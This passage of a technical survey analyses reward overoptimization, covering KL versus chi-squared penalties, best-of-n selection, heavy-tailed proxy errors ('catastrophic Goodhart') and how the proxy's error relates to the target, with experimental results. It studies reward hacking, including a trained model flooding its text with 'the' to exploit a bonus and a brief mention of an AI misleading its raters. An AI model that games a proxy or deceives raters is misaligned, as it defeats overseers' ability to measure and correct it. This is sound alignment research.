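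The 2024 paper's practical method is a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's objective contains the logarithm of the density ratio, log w, which acts as a KL penalty. Replacing log w with w + log w adds a chi-squared penalty. The number of comparisons the new method needs for a given regret grows in proportion to C*, but also exponentially with the range of the true reward. One reason for the exponential growth is that people almost always prefer the better of two answers when the difference in reward is large, so their choices reveal little about how large it is.

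Huang and colleagues tested the new method and DPO on summarization with a model of about one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries against a baseline. With β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, the win rates were close, at 56.5 percent for the new method and 55.8 percent for DPO. With β = 0.005, the new method's win rate was 50.6 percent after one pass and 51.6 percent after four, while DPO's fell from 14.7 percent to 0.5 percent.

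### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has no separate penalty, so the number of draws determines both how widely it searches and how far it moves from the base distribution. Suppose 99 percent of answers have a true reward of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.9, while the other 1 percent have a true reward of 0 and a proxy score of 1. The error is again 0.1. Best-of-n returns a bad answer whenever it draws one, so its mean true reward is 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ.

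| Draws n | Mean true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 |

The policy that maximizes E_Q(U) − e√C raises the share of bad answers only from 1 to 2 percent and has a mean true reward of 0.88.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-n, up to a constant factor, by

C* · log(1/e)/n + e√n,

once n is somewhat larger than C*. The first term falls as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include an answer as good as the comparison policy's. The second term grows because the coverage coefficient of best-of-n rises in proportion to n. The authors also construct cases in which the regret really does grow like e√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

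With the best choice of n, the bound is proportional to the cube root of C* · e² · log(1/e). In general, best-of-n cannot achieve a better dependence on e, even if the developer knows the ideal n. If the error falls by a factor of 1,000, the best-of-n bound falls by a factor of only about 100, while the bound for a chi-squared penalty falls by a factor of 1,000.

Best-of-n does much better if the comparison policy raises no answer's probability by a factor much larger than its average ratio C*. This holds when answers are either right or wrong, because dropping the wrong answers raises the probability of every right one by the same factor. A well-chosen n then gives a regret close to the lower bound.

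Most of the paper's experiments used tasks of this kind, which may explain why the differences were often small. On grade-school math problems with the small language model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent when a weak reward model chose the answers, while the chi-squared method with its best β raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest of the four reward models, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the chi-squared method raised it by 12.4 percent.

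### Other goals and other kinds of error

The case for a chi-squared penalty depends on measuring success by the mean reward and the proxy's quality by its squared error. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by the win rate, how often a policy's answer beats one from the reference policy. They measure the proxy's quality by how often it disagrees with the target about which of two typical answers is better. If the proxy and target disagree about 1 percent of such pairs, they disagree about at most 10 percent of pairs in which one answer comes from best-of-10.

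With these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the chi-squared method's regret can be larger by any given factor. An extremely bad answer can greatly lower the mean reward but can lose only one comparison, so the rare bad answers that justify a chi-squared penalty matter much less. Best-of-n can still get worse as n grows. Sriraman and Block avoid this with top-fraction selection, which draws many answers and returns a random one from a fixed top share. But their guarantee does not extend to the mean reward, because a proxy can rank almost every pair correctly and still be badly wrong about a few extremely bad answers.

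KL penalties also look better under other assumptions. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds random noise to the proxy scores before selecting the highest, partly to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With enough draws, this is equivalent to exponential weighting. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed under the base policy, a suitable amount of noise limits the regret to about 3e√C*. This bound does not apply to the four-answer example, where the error is zero on 99 percent of outputs and as large as possible on the rest. However, the required number of draws grows exponentially with the range of the reward divided by the noise level.

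*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that when a developer's actual goal is the reward minus a KL penalty, good coverage of the single best policy is necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed dataset. The worst-case weakness of KL penalties therefore applies when the developer uses them to get more unpenalized reward.

A chi-squared penalty can also be more cautious than a particular prompt requires. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared several selection rules with up to 1,024 draws. As the number of draws grew, the true reward from best-of-n rose and then fell, while the true reward from the chi-squared method didn't fall but stopped improving early. The paper's own rule moves between a KL and a chi-squared penalty for each prompt, and is more cautious when many answers score close to the maximum. It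 reached higher true rewards than the chi-squared method and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n.

Since e is an average over all answers, a penalty based on e and C treats any two answers with the same score alike, even if the reward model is much more likely to have misjudged one of them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate the uncertainty of each answer separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the answer's score.

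On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 draws. With the uncertainty penalty, it peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at 512. Although the network had trained only on math problems, the penalty also raised final accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, from 1.7 to 11.0 percent. Ignoring the learned reward and selecting the least unusual answer gave 22.1 percent, so on these tasks the reward model's scores made the selection worse.

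## What do assumptions about tails add, and when does a KL limit suffice?

The guarantees so far are weak because a known variance allows very rare, very large errors. An assumption about tails limits how common such extremes can be. If we know only the variance, a KL limit doesn't help, because a policy with a KL divergence close to zero can still lower the target by any amount. A KL limit suffices if the extremes are at least as rare as a normal distribution's. If the proxy is also normal and r is above about 0.71, even extreme selection raises the target.

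### Large errors at a small KL divergence

Suppose a share p of outcomes has an error of about 1/√p and the rest have an error just below zero, so that the error has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a policy then makes the large-error outcomes common enough to raise the mean error by 10 standard deviations.

| Base share of bad outcomes | Size of the error | Optimized share | KL (nats) | Distance D |
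|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10 |

The KL divergence goes to zero as p does, but the mean error stays at 10, so no KL limit above zero rules this out. In the decomposition V = rU + √(1 − r²) · Z, a fall of 10 in the remainder Z lowers the target by 4.4 standard deviations at r = 0.9.

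D is 10 in every row, but the KL divergence shrinks because it gives much less weight to large density ratios. By the mean-shift inequality, no policy with a smaller D can raise the mean error by 10. A chi-squared limit therefore bounds the increase in mean error whenever the error has finite variance. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2020) derives the mean-shift inequality from a general theory of such bounds and identifies it with the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound in statistics.

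A limit on D also limits the KL divergence, which is at most log(1 + D²), but a limit on the KL divergence does not generally limit D. Selecting the top fraction q is an exception, because the KL divergence is then log(1/q), which determines q and therefore D. A KL limit can fail to limit D when a policy's density ratios can vary freely, as a trained policy's can.

### Heavy tails

Each row of the table has a different base distribution, but a developer has only one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a single distribution is enough if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail decays more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and so is the lognormal, even though all its moments are finite.

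Their Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any M and any ε above zero, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

To prove it, pick a number c above M and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of values above t to c/t, and keep their proportions to one another the same. These values all exceed t, so they contribute more than c to the mean. If the original probability of exceeding t is F(t), the KL divergence is at most about

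(c/t) · log(1/F(t)).

In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so this KL divergence goes to zero as t increases. For a normal distribution, log(1/F(t)) is about t²/2, so the divergence grows in proportion to t.

For example, take Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, and let c = 5. With a threshold of 1,000, the mean rises by about 7.5 standard deviations with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, it rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of 0.0013 nats. The distance D is about 340 in the first case and 3,400 in the second, so a moderate chi-squared limit would rule out both.

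Theorem 2 is the counterpart for light-tailed distributions. For these, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the shift in the mean goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models, which write a text by appending one token at a time, with a reward that depends only on the finished text. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean reward above M and an average per-token KL divergence below ε. The proof reweights whole texts as in Theorem 1, then works out the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. The KL divergence between the two distributions of texts is small and equals the sum of the per-token divergences, so each of those is small too.

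If the target is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, the mean proxy reward can grow without limit as the KL divergence goes to zero, while, by Theorem 2, the mean target reward stays close to the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. All three theorems hold whether or not the error is independent of the target.

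Replacing the KL limit with a KL penalty does not help. For any penalty strength β, the mean proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence has no maximum, because the mean reward can be as large as we like while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

The theorems show that such policies exist but leave open whether training can find them. To test this, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on the score of a reward model plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". They adjusted the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later its answers contained a very large number of them, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

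### When a KL limit is enough

One inequality separates the two cases. Let X have mean 0 under P, and let λ be any positive number for which E_P(e^(λX)) is finite. Exponential weighting by λX gives a distribution with density ratio e^(λX)/E_P(e^(λX)). The KL divergence of Q from this distribution cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

λ · E_Q(X) ≤ KL + log E_P(e^(λX)),

where KL is the divergence of Q from P. Dividing by λ limits the mean of X. If no such λ exists, the inequality gives nothing, and no other argument can help. Agrawal and Horel prove that a KL limit restricts how far a mean can move in either direction exactly when E_P(e^(λX)) is finite for all λ in some interval around zero. Otherwise, there is a policy at a finite KL divergence under which X has no finite mean.

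A finite fourth or tenth moment of X therefore does not guarantee that a KL limit works. All moments of the lognormal distribution are finite, and Theorem 1 still applies to it.

A quantity X with mean 0 is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if log E_P(e^(λX)) is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality. Substituting it into the inequality gives E_Q(X) ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2, and the best choice of λ gives

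E_Q(X) ≤ σ · √(2 · KL).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this bound to explain why researchers had often seen rewards grow like the square root of the KL divergence. If rewards are sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, no training algorithm can exceed the bound. For best-of-1,000 with σ = 1, the bound is 3.44 standard deviations, compared with 22.3 from the variance alone. A normal proxy gains 3.24.

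Exponential weighting reaches the limit exactly when the reward is normal. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* from a formula that holds for any reward. If training subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward, then log w equals U/β minus a constant. The mean of log w under Q is the KL divergence of Q from P, and its mean under P is minus the KL divergence of P from Q. The proxy gain is therefore β times the sum of the two divergences. For a normal reward the two divergences are equal, and the gain equals the limit, σ√(2 · KL).

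Exponential tails are a borderline case, where a KL limit still holds but is weaker. Mroueh also covers sub-gamma quantities, whose tails lie between normal and exponential. Their limit is σ√(2 · KL) + c · KL, where c measures how slowly the tail thins out. For an exponential distribution with variance 1, both σ and c can be 1. The limit then puts the mean of the top 0.1 percent at most 10.6 standard deviations above the overall mean, and the actual figure is 6.9.

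The parameter σ is always at least as large as the standard deviation, and it can be much larger. In the two-point example with p = 1/10,000, the standard deviation is 1 and σ is about 23. A developer who has measured the variance of an error still needs separate evidence about σ.

### Higher moments

Known moments beyond the variance do help if we also know the share of outcomes that a policy keeps. Hölder's inequality generalizes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any two exponents j and k above 1 with 1/j + 1/k = 1,

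E_Q(X) = E_P(wX) ≤ (E_P(w^j))^(1/j) · (E_P(|X|^k))^(1/k).

With j = k = 2, this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A larger k requires a higher moment of X, but j is then closer to 1, so large density ratios count for less. For a policy that keeps a share q, the bound becomes

E_Q(X) ≤ (E_P(|X|^k)/q)^(1/k).

A standard normal distribution has a fourth moment of 3. For the top 0.1 percent, k = 4 then gives a limit of (3,000)^(1/4), or 7.4, compared with 31.6 from the variance alone. Using the fourth moment and the variance together lowers the limit to 6.8. The sixth moment gives 5.0 and the eighth gives 4.2. The fourteenth gives the lowest limit, 3.8, which is close to the sub-Gaussian limit of 3.7.

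The next table gives upper limits on the mean error in a group that makes up the given share of outcomes. The error has mean 0 and variance 1, and σ = 1 in the sub-Gaussian row. The fourth-moment row uses Hölder's inequality alone.

| What else we know about the error | Top 0.1% | Top 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6 | 316 |
| Single-peaked | 29.8 | 298 |
| Symmetric | 22.4 | 224 |
| Symmetric and single-peaked | 21.1 | 211 |
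| Fourth moment of 3 | 7.4 | 23.4 |
| Never more than 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sub-Gaussian | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Normal | 3.4 | 4.5 |

### Symmetry and a single peak

Assumptions about shape, such as symmetry or a single peak, improve only the constant in the limit. In the first four rows of the table, the limit is proportional to 1/√q for small q, where q is the share kept, so it grows tenfold when q falls by a factor of 100. An assumption about the fourth moment changes the rate to q^(−1/4), and assuming a sub-Gaussian tail changes it to √(2 · log(1/q)).

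Assuming that a distribution is symmetric and single-peaked helps so little because it can still have long, flat tails. The worst such distribution for the top 0.1 percent places 99.7 percent of outcomes at zero and spreads the other 0.3 percent evenly between −31.6 and 31.6. The top 0.1 percent then lies between 10.5 and 31.6 and averages 21.1.

The classical bounds on tail probabilities have the same limitation. Gauss showed in 1823 that the probability of a value at least t standard deviations from the peak is at most 4/(9t²), for large enough t, when the standard deviation is also measured from the peak. In 1980, Vysochanskij and Petunin extended this to deviations from the mean. At three standard deviations the bound is 4.9 percent, compared with Chebyshev's 11.1 percent. The factor of 4/9 is useful in quality control, but the bound still falls only as 1/t².

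For a fixed threshold below the mean, van Eekelen finds that assumptions about shape give larger improvements. If we keep everything above −0.5, the mean of the values we keep can be at most 2 given only the variance, 1 if the distribution is also symmetric, and 0.62 if it also has a single peak. For a normal distribution, it is 0.51. Shape assumptions do not help when the threshold is at or above the mean, but his numerical examples show that knowing more moments does. With the first four moments of a standard normal distribution, the bound on the mean is finite for thresholds below 1, and with the first six, for thresholds below about 1.73.

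### Bounded rewards

Every bounded quantity is sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half its range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL limit keeps the mean shift to at most √(KL/2), a bound known as Pinsker's inequality. A limit of 0.02 nats allows the mean to move by at most 0.1, but at 2 nats the bound is 1, which is the whole range and so excludes nothing.

A KL limit can therefore be enough in principle when rewards are bounded, yet give almost no protection in practice. In the previous section's four-answer example, rewards were between 0 and 1, and optimizing with a weak KL penalty still led to a regret of 0.5. Bounding the rewards limits the size of an error, but it doesn't limit how much a policy can exploit a rare error at a moderate KL divergence.

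Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's rewards are always bounded, because there are only finitely many texts of limited length. They treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

A developer can also clip the proxy, which removes the incentive to pursue enormous scores. Systems that play Atari games often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can make the proxy worse. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses if its rewards were clipped. Clipping the proxy also doesn't limit how bad the target can be.

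### Extreme selection with a normal proxy

Suppose the proxy is normal and the remainder Z is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1 and uncorrelated with the proxy, though it may depend on the proxy in other ways. For any policy,

E_Q(V) ≥ r · a − √(1 − r²) · √(2 · KL).

For top-fraction selection at r = 0.9, the guaranteed gains are:

| Share kept | Variance only | Fourth moment of Z is 3 | Z is sub-Gaussian | Gain if jointly normal |
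|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.58 |
| 1% | −1.78 | 0.58 | 1.08 | 2.40 |
| 0.1% | −10.7 | −0.20 | 1.41 | 3.03 |
| 1 in a million | −431 | −13.7 | 2.16 | 4.45 |

With a sub-Gaussian remainder, stricter selection increases the guarantee. When q is very small, the proxy gain of a normal proxy is close to √(2 · log(1/q)), and the largest possible fall in Z has the same size. The guarantee under extreme selection is therefore positive if r exceeds √(1 − r²), which means r must be above 1/√2, or about 0.71. The threshold is slightly higher for less extreme selection, at 0.74 for the top 0.1 percent and 0.75 for the top 1 percent.

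Exponential weighting benefits even more. Its proxy gain is exactly √(2 · KL), so the guaranteed gain is (r − √(1 − r²)) · √(2 · KL), which is positive at every KL divergence when r exceeds 0.71. When we knew only the variance of Z, the guaranteed gain for r = 0.9 stopped being positive at 1.4 nats. The guaranteed gain for best-of-8,192 also rises, from about −24 to about +1.7.

The threshold of 0.71 cannot be lowered without another assumption, as the following example shows. Let Z equal U when U is between −1.54 and 1.54, and −U otherwise. Z still has a standard normal distribution, so it is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1. It is also uncorrelated with U, because the contributions to the covariance from the middle and the two ends cancel. When U is above 1.54, the target is (r − √(1 − r²)) · U. At r = 0.9, the target rises in this range by 0.46 for each standard deviation of the proxy. At r = 0.6,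 it falls by 0.2, so keeping the top 0.1 percent by proxy lowers the average target by 0.67, and stricter selection lowers it further.

The guarantee depends heavily on σ. For a general σ, the threshold for r is σ/√(1 + σ²), which is 0.89 at σ = 2 and 0.95 at σ = 3. Earlier, a target that stops improving at a proxy score of 0.27 limited every guarantee at r = 0.9 to 0.81 standard deviations. Some guarantees in the table exceed 2 because assuming σ = 1 excludes that target, whose remainder has a σ of at least 2.06. The excluded target is quite plausible, and none of its values are extreme. A useful guarantee at r = 0.9 therefore requires a sub-Gaussian remainder with σ well below 2, which is a stricter condition than "sub-Gaussian" suggests.

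### The measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in 2024, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat, which is a more realistic base distribution than random tokens.

They used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the largest values by the smallest of them, then averages the logarithms of the ratios. If the chance of exceeding t falls like t^(−α), the estimate settles near 1/α as the number of largest values used varies. The estimate is positive even for a normal distribution, so a positive value alone is not evidence of a heavy tail.

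| Reward model | Texts | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | Heavier than normal; Hill estimate about 0.20 at the top, but unstable |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Llama 7B-chat | Approximately normal; Hill estimate does not settle |

The authors conclude that the rewards are consistent with light tails, and consider the second row ambiguous. Taken at face value, an estimate of 0.20 would mean a power law with α = 5, which has finite variance but for which a KL limit guarantees nothing.

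Random samples rarely include the most extreme texts, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an adversarial method that uses the model's gradients. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. Theorem 1 describes the opposite, a large gain in reward with a small KL divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out better ones.

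Later work found similar evidence about the proxy's upper tail. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, on questions from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. In nine sets of scores, the top 20 percent closely followed a normal curve, although the rest of the distribution was skewed and had several peaks. This fit is limited evidence about much rarer scores, such as the top millionth.

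Sampling error also makes tail shape hard to estimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) uses a shape parameter that is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential-type tails and negative for bounded ones. If the true value is zero, the standard error of the usual estimate is about 1/√n, where n is the number of values above the chosen threshold. With 100 such values, the standard error is about 0.10, so an estimate of 0.20 would be only two standard errors from zero. Published estimates can also measure different things. Hsu and colleagues apply the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − score) for scores between 0 and 1, so their tail index describes how answers cluster near the maximum score, not whether scores can become very large.

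All these measurements concern the proxy, but the guarantee depends on the lower tail of the remainder Z, which includes the target. A reward model can have normal scores even if a few of the answers it scores highest are disastrous. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) is more relevant because it separates scores by whether the answer was correct. It covers 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the means and variances suggest that incorrect answers may dominate among the very highest scores.

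## Which assumptions about how the proxy's error arises strengthen the guarantee?

The worst cases so far concentrate the proxy's errors in the outcomes a policy selects. Real errors have causes, such as luck in a test, a forgotten consideration or bad weather, and knowing the cause can rule out the worst arrangements. For example, with a normal proxy and r = 0.9, keeping the 1% of outcomes that score highest on the proxy could lower the target by 1.78 standard deviations. If the target's average rises linearly with the proxy, the same selection raises the target by 2.40 standard deviations.

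### A target that rises linearly with the proxy

Suppose that outcomes with a proxy score of u have an average target value of ru, whatever u is. Statisticians call this a linear regression of V on U. Any policy whose density ratio depends only on the proxy score then gains exactly r · a, because we can average the target within each score first:

E_Q(V) = E_P(w(U) · V) = E_P(w(U) · rU) = r · a.

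The distance D does not appear, so selection can be as strict as we like. Top-fraction selection, best-of-n and exponential weighting all meet the condition on the policy because they treat outcomes with equal scores alike, but a trained policy may not meet it. Among answers with the same score, it may mostly produce the ones that are easiest to learn, and these may be worse than the rest.

Joint normality implies a linear regression, as does any other elliptical distribution (one whose contours of equal density are ellipses), even one with heavy tails. The assumption is plausible when proxy and target are both sums of many small influences, such as the results of two long exams, but less so for outcomes that get an extreme score for one unusual reason.

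Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case for a proxy that equals the target plus a possibly correlated error. Let the target have variance v, the error variance e, and let c be their covariance. When we keep only scores above a high threshold t, the target's mean grows like

t · (v + c)/(v + e + 2c).

The fraction is the slope of the regression. The assumption that v exceeds e ensures that this slope is positive, but a positive correlation is enough.

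They also show that the correlation within the selected group tends to zero as selection gets stricter. With r = 0.9 overall, it is 0.54 among the top hundredth and 0.37 among the top millionth. They call this "benign" because the target keeps rising. A weak correlation among selected outputs therefore doesn't show that selection has stopped working, since a narrow range of scores weakens the correlation by itself.

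### A target that never falls as the proxy rises

A weaker assumption is that m(u), the average target value at proxy score u, never falls as u rises. Any policy whose density ratio also never falls with the score then does at least as well as the base distribution. This follows from Chebyshev's association inequality. Draw two outcomes independently from P, with scores U and U′. The product

(w(U) − w(U′)) · (m(U) − m(U′))

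is never negative, because the higher score has at least as high a value of both functions. Multiplying out and taking means gives E_P(wm) ≥ E_P(w) · E_P(m). The right side is 0, because m has mean 0, and the left side is the target gain.

Stricter top-fraction selection never hurts either, since it only removes the lowest scores that remain. But it may soon stop helping. Suppose the proxy is normal and the target is 1 when the proxy exceeds −1, as it does for 84 percent of outcomes, and 0 otherwise. The correlation is 0.66. A target value of 1 is 0.43 standard deviations above the target's mean, so no policy can gain more than that. Keeping the top half already achieves this gain. If the regression of the target on the proxy were linear, with the same correlation, keeping the top hundredth would gain 1.76 standard deviations.

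The assumption also guarantees a minimum gain from strict selection. At r = 0.9, the cut-off linear policy from an earlier section gains at least 0.81 for every target, so m must reach at least 0.81 at some score. If m never falls, it is at least 0.81 at all higher scores too, and keeping only those scores gains at least 0.81. At r = 0.66, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.37.

A developer can plot m over the range of scores that the base distribution produces, but not beyond it. In the highway example from the first section, the average target at proxy scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2 is −0.56, 0, 1 and −2, respectively. The average target rises with the proxy across 95 percent of the base distribution and falls only at the highest score, the score that optimization favors.

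### Errors that are independent of the target

People often model a test score as ability plus luck, with luck independent of ability. More generally, let the proxy be U = V + X, where the error X is independent of the target V. Neither U nor V needs to be standardized.

Under this assumption, selecting outcomes whose proxy value is at least a threshold t never lowers the mean of the target V. An outcome with target value v passes if its error is at least t − v, which is more likely the higher v is. The ratio of V's density after selection to its density before therefore never falls as V rises, and the result follows from Chebyshev's inequality. The same argument covers best-of-n and exponential weighting.

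How much selection helps depends on the tail of the error. In every row of this table, the target is normally distributed and the target and error each have a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation is always 0.71.

| Distribution of the error | Gain, top 0.01% | Gain, top millionth | Limit of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.80 | 3.50 | None |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 |

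Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of the top and bottom rows. Their Theorem 5 requires a subexponential error, meaning that the sum of two independent copies exceeds a high value about twice as often as one copy does, so a very large sum usually comes from one very large term. If the error's tail is also heavier than the target's by a factor that grows faster than t, the mean target among outcomes scoring above t returns to its base value as t increases. Under Theorem 6, the mean target instead grows without limit if the target has no upper bound and the error's chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by its chance of exceeding t, goes to zero.

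Let F(t) be the probability that the error exceeds t. Selecting scores above t weights each target value v in proportion to F(t − v), so F(t − 1)/F(t) measures how strongly selection favours a target value of 1 over a value of 0. For a standard normal error and t = 5, this ratio is about 110. For an error whose tail shrinks like t⁻³ and t = 100, it is only 1.03, so selection leaves the distribution of ordinary target values almost unchanged. Most of the proof of Theorem 5 shows that unusual cases, such as a target value close to t, are too rare to matter.

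The proof of Theorem 6 considers an arbitrary level c. Selection multiplies the odds of a target below c, relative to one above c + 1, by at most F(t − c)/F(t − c − 1). This bound goes to zero as t grows, so the probability that a selected target is below c also goes to zero. For an exponential error, F(t − 1)/F(t) is instead the same at every t, and the gain converges to a positive number.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. They gave the target a standard deviation of 2 and the error a standard deviation of 1, so r = 0.89. With normal errors, the target kept rising with n. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, the target rose and then declined, and in five of six combinations the decline began at around 100 to 1,000 draws. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite, the target never rose noticeably.

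Their Theorem 4 concerns training with a KL penalty. If target and error are light-tailed and the target has no upper bound, the mean target grows without limit as the penalty strength β goes to zero. The theorem's formal statement omits independence, but the paper's discussion lists it as a requirement. Independence also gives a short proof. The optimal density ratio is proportional to

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β).

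The factor that contains X has no effect on the distribution of V, so the target does exactly as well as if the developer had optimized it directly with the same β. The error only uses up KL divergence. (For this optimum to exist at every β, both tails must be thinner than any exponential.)

### Errors that depend on the target

The assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the target is a strong one. It cannot hold for an imperfect pass/fail check of a pass/fail target, because the check can err only by failing good outcomes or passing bad ones, so the direction of the error depends on the target. It is also implausible when the behaviour that earns an undeserved score is itself harmful, as when an AI system misleads the people who rate it.

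Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem not to be independent of the target. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), optimizing small reward models too far lowered true performance. Independent light-tailed errors would not cause this decline, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed. However, they also mention that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

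A weaker condition, that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of the target, is not enough, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. The target is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the target is between −1 and 1, and is otherwise zero. The highest scores then come almost entirely from outcomes with large errors, whose target values are at most 1. As selection gets stricter, the mean target tends to 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the conclusion is the same.) If every outcome had errors of this size, the mean target would rise without limit, so making the proxy perfectly accurate for the best outcomes makes strict selection worse.

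Selection becomes harmful if we change the example slightly so that the errors occur only when the target is between −2 and −1. The proxy is still unbiased at every target value, and its correlation with the target is 0.80. But keeping only scores above 4, about 0.05 percent of outcomes, lowers the average target by about one standard deviation.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the target, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which one holds. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the dependence between the error and the target also matters. In their example of the strong law, the target has an exponential distribution with mean 1, while the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest when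 the target is close to zero, its minimum. If the chance of an error above x is x⁻³, the correlation between proxy and target is 0.65, but outcomes with proxy scores above 30 have an average target value of about 0.00004.

In this example, a lighter tail makes the result worse. If the error's tail falls like x^(−α), the mean target above a threshold t falls like t^(−α), so it approaches zero faster for larger α. A light tail alone therefore does not protect the target if the largest errors occur in the worst outcomes.

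### Targets that are linear in known features

Liu and colleagues assume that the target is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. In traffic, the features might be speed, acceleration and the gaps between cars. Suppose the features f₁, …, f_d are uncorrelated under P, with mean 0 and variance 1. Whitening, a change of variables, puts other features in this form, provided none is constant under P or an exact combination of the others.

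The target is θ₁f₁ + … + θ_d f_d, and since its variance is 1, the squared weights add up to 1. If the policy shifts the mean of feature i by δᵢ, the target gain is θ₁δ₁ + … + θ_d δ_d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

δ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).

The shift in feature means, δ, thus replaces the distance D. If the proxy is also a weighted sum of these features, the earlier derivation gives an exact worst case of

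r · a − √(1 − r²) · √(δ² − a²).

Each δᵢ is the covariance of the density ratio w with a feature, so the shift δ measures only the part of w − 1 that is linear in the features and is never larger than D. For example, selecting the top 1% by a normally distributed proxy gives a = 2.67 and D = 9.95. If it also shifts the features that are uncorrelated with the proxy by a total of 1, √(δ² − a²) is 1. At r = 0.9, using δ instead of D raises the guaranteed gain from −1.78 to 1.96.

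The bound can apply even to outcomes that the base distribution never produces. D is then infinite, but δ is finite as long as the new outcomes have finite feature values. However, we have to assume that the same weighted sum is correct for those outcomes.

Liu and colleagues also require the weights to be non-negative, which makes sense if more of each feature is better. A policy that raises the mean of every feature then cannot lower the target, whatever the target's correlation with the proxy. The worst case generally has no formula under this restriction, so they solve for it numerically. For simplicity, they restrict the weights of the whitened features, which is not the same as restricting the original weights if the original features are correlated.

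A missing feature can undo much of the improvement. Suppose that a feature outside the list, uncorrelated with those on it, accounts for a share κ² of the target's variance. It can use the part of the density ratio that the known features leave over, and the worst case becomes

r · a − √(1 − r² − κ²) · √(δ² − a²) − κ · √(D² − δ²).

For the same selection of the top hundredth:

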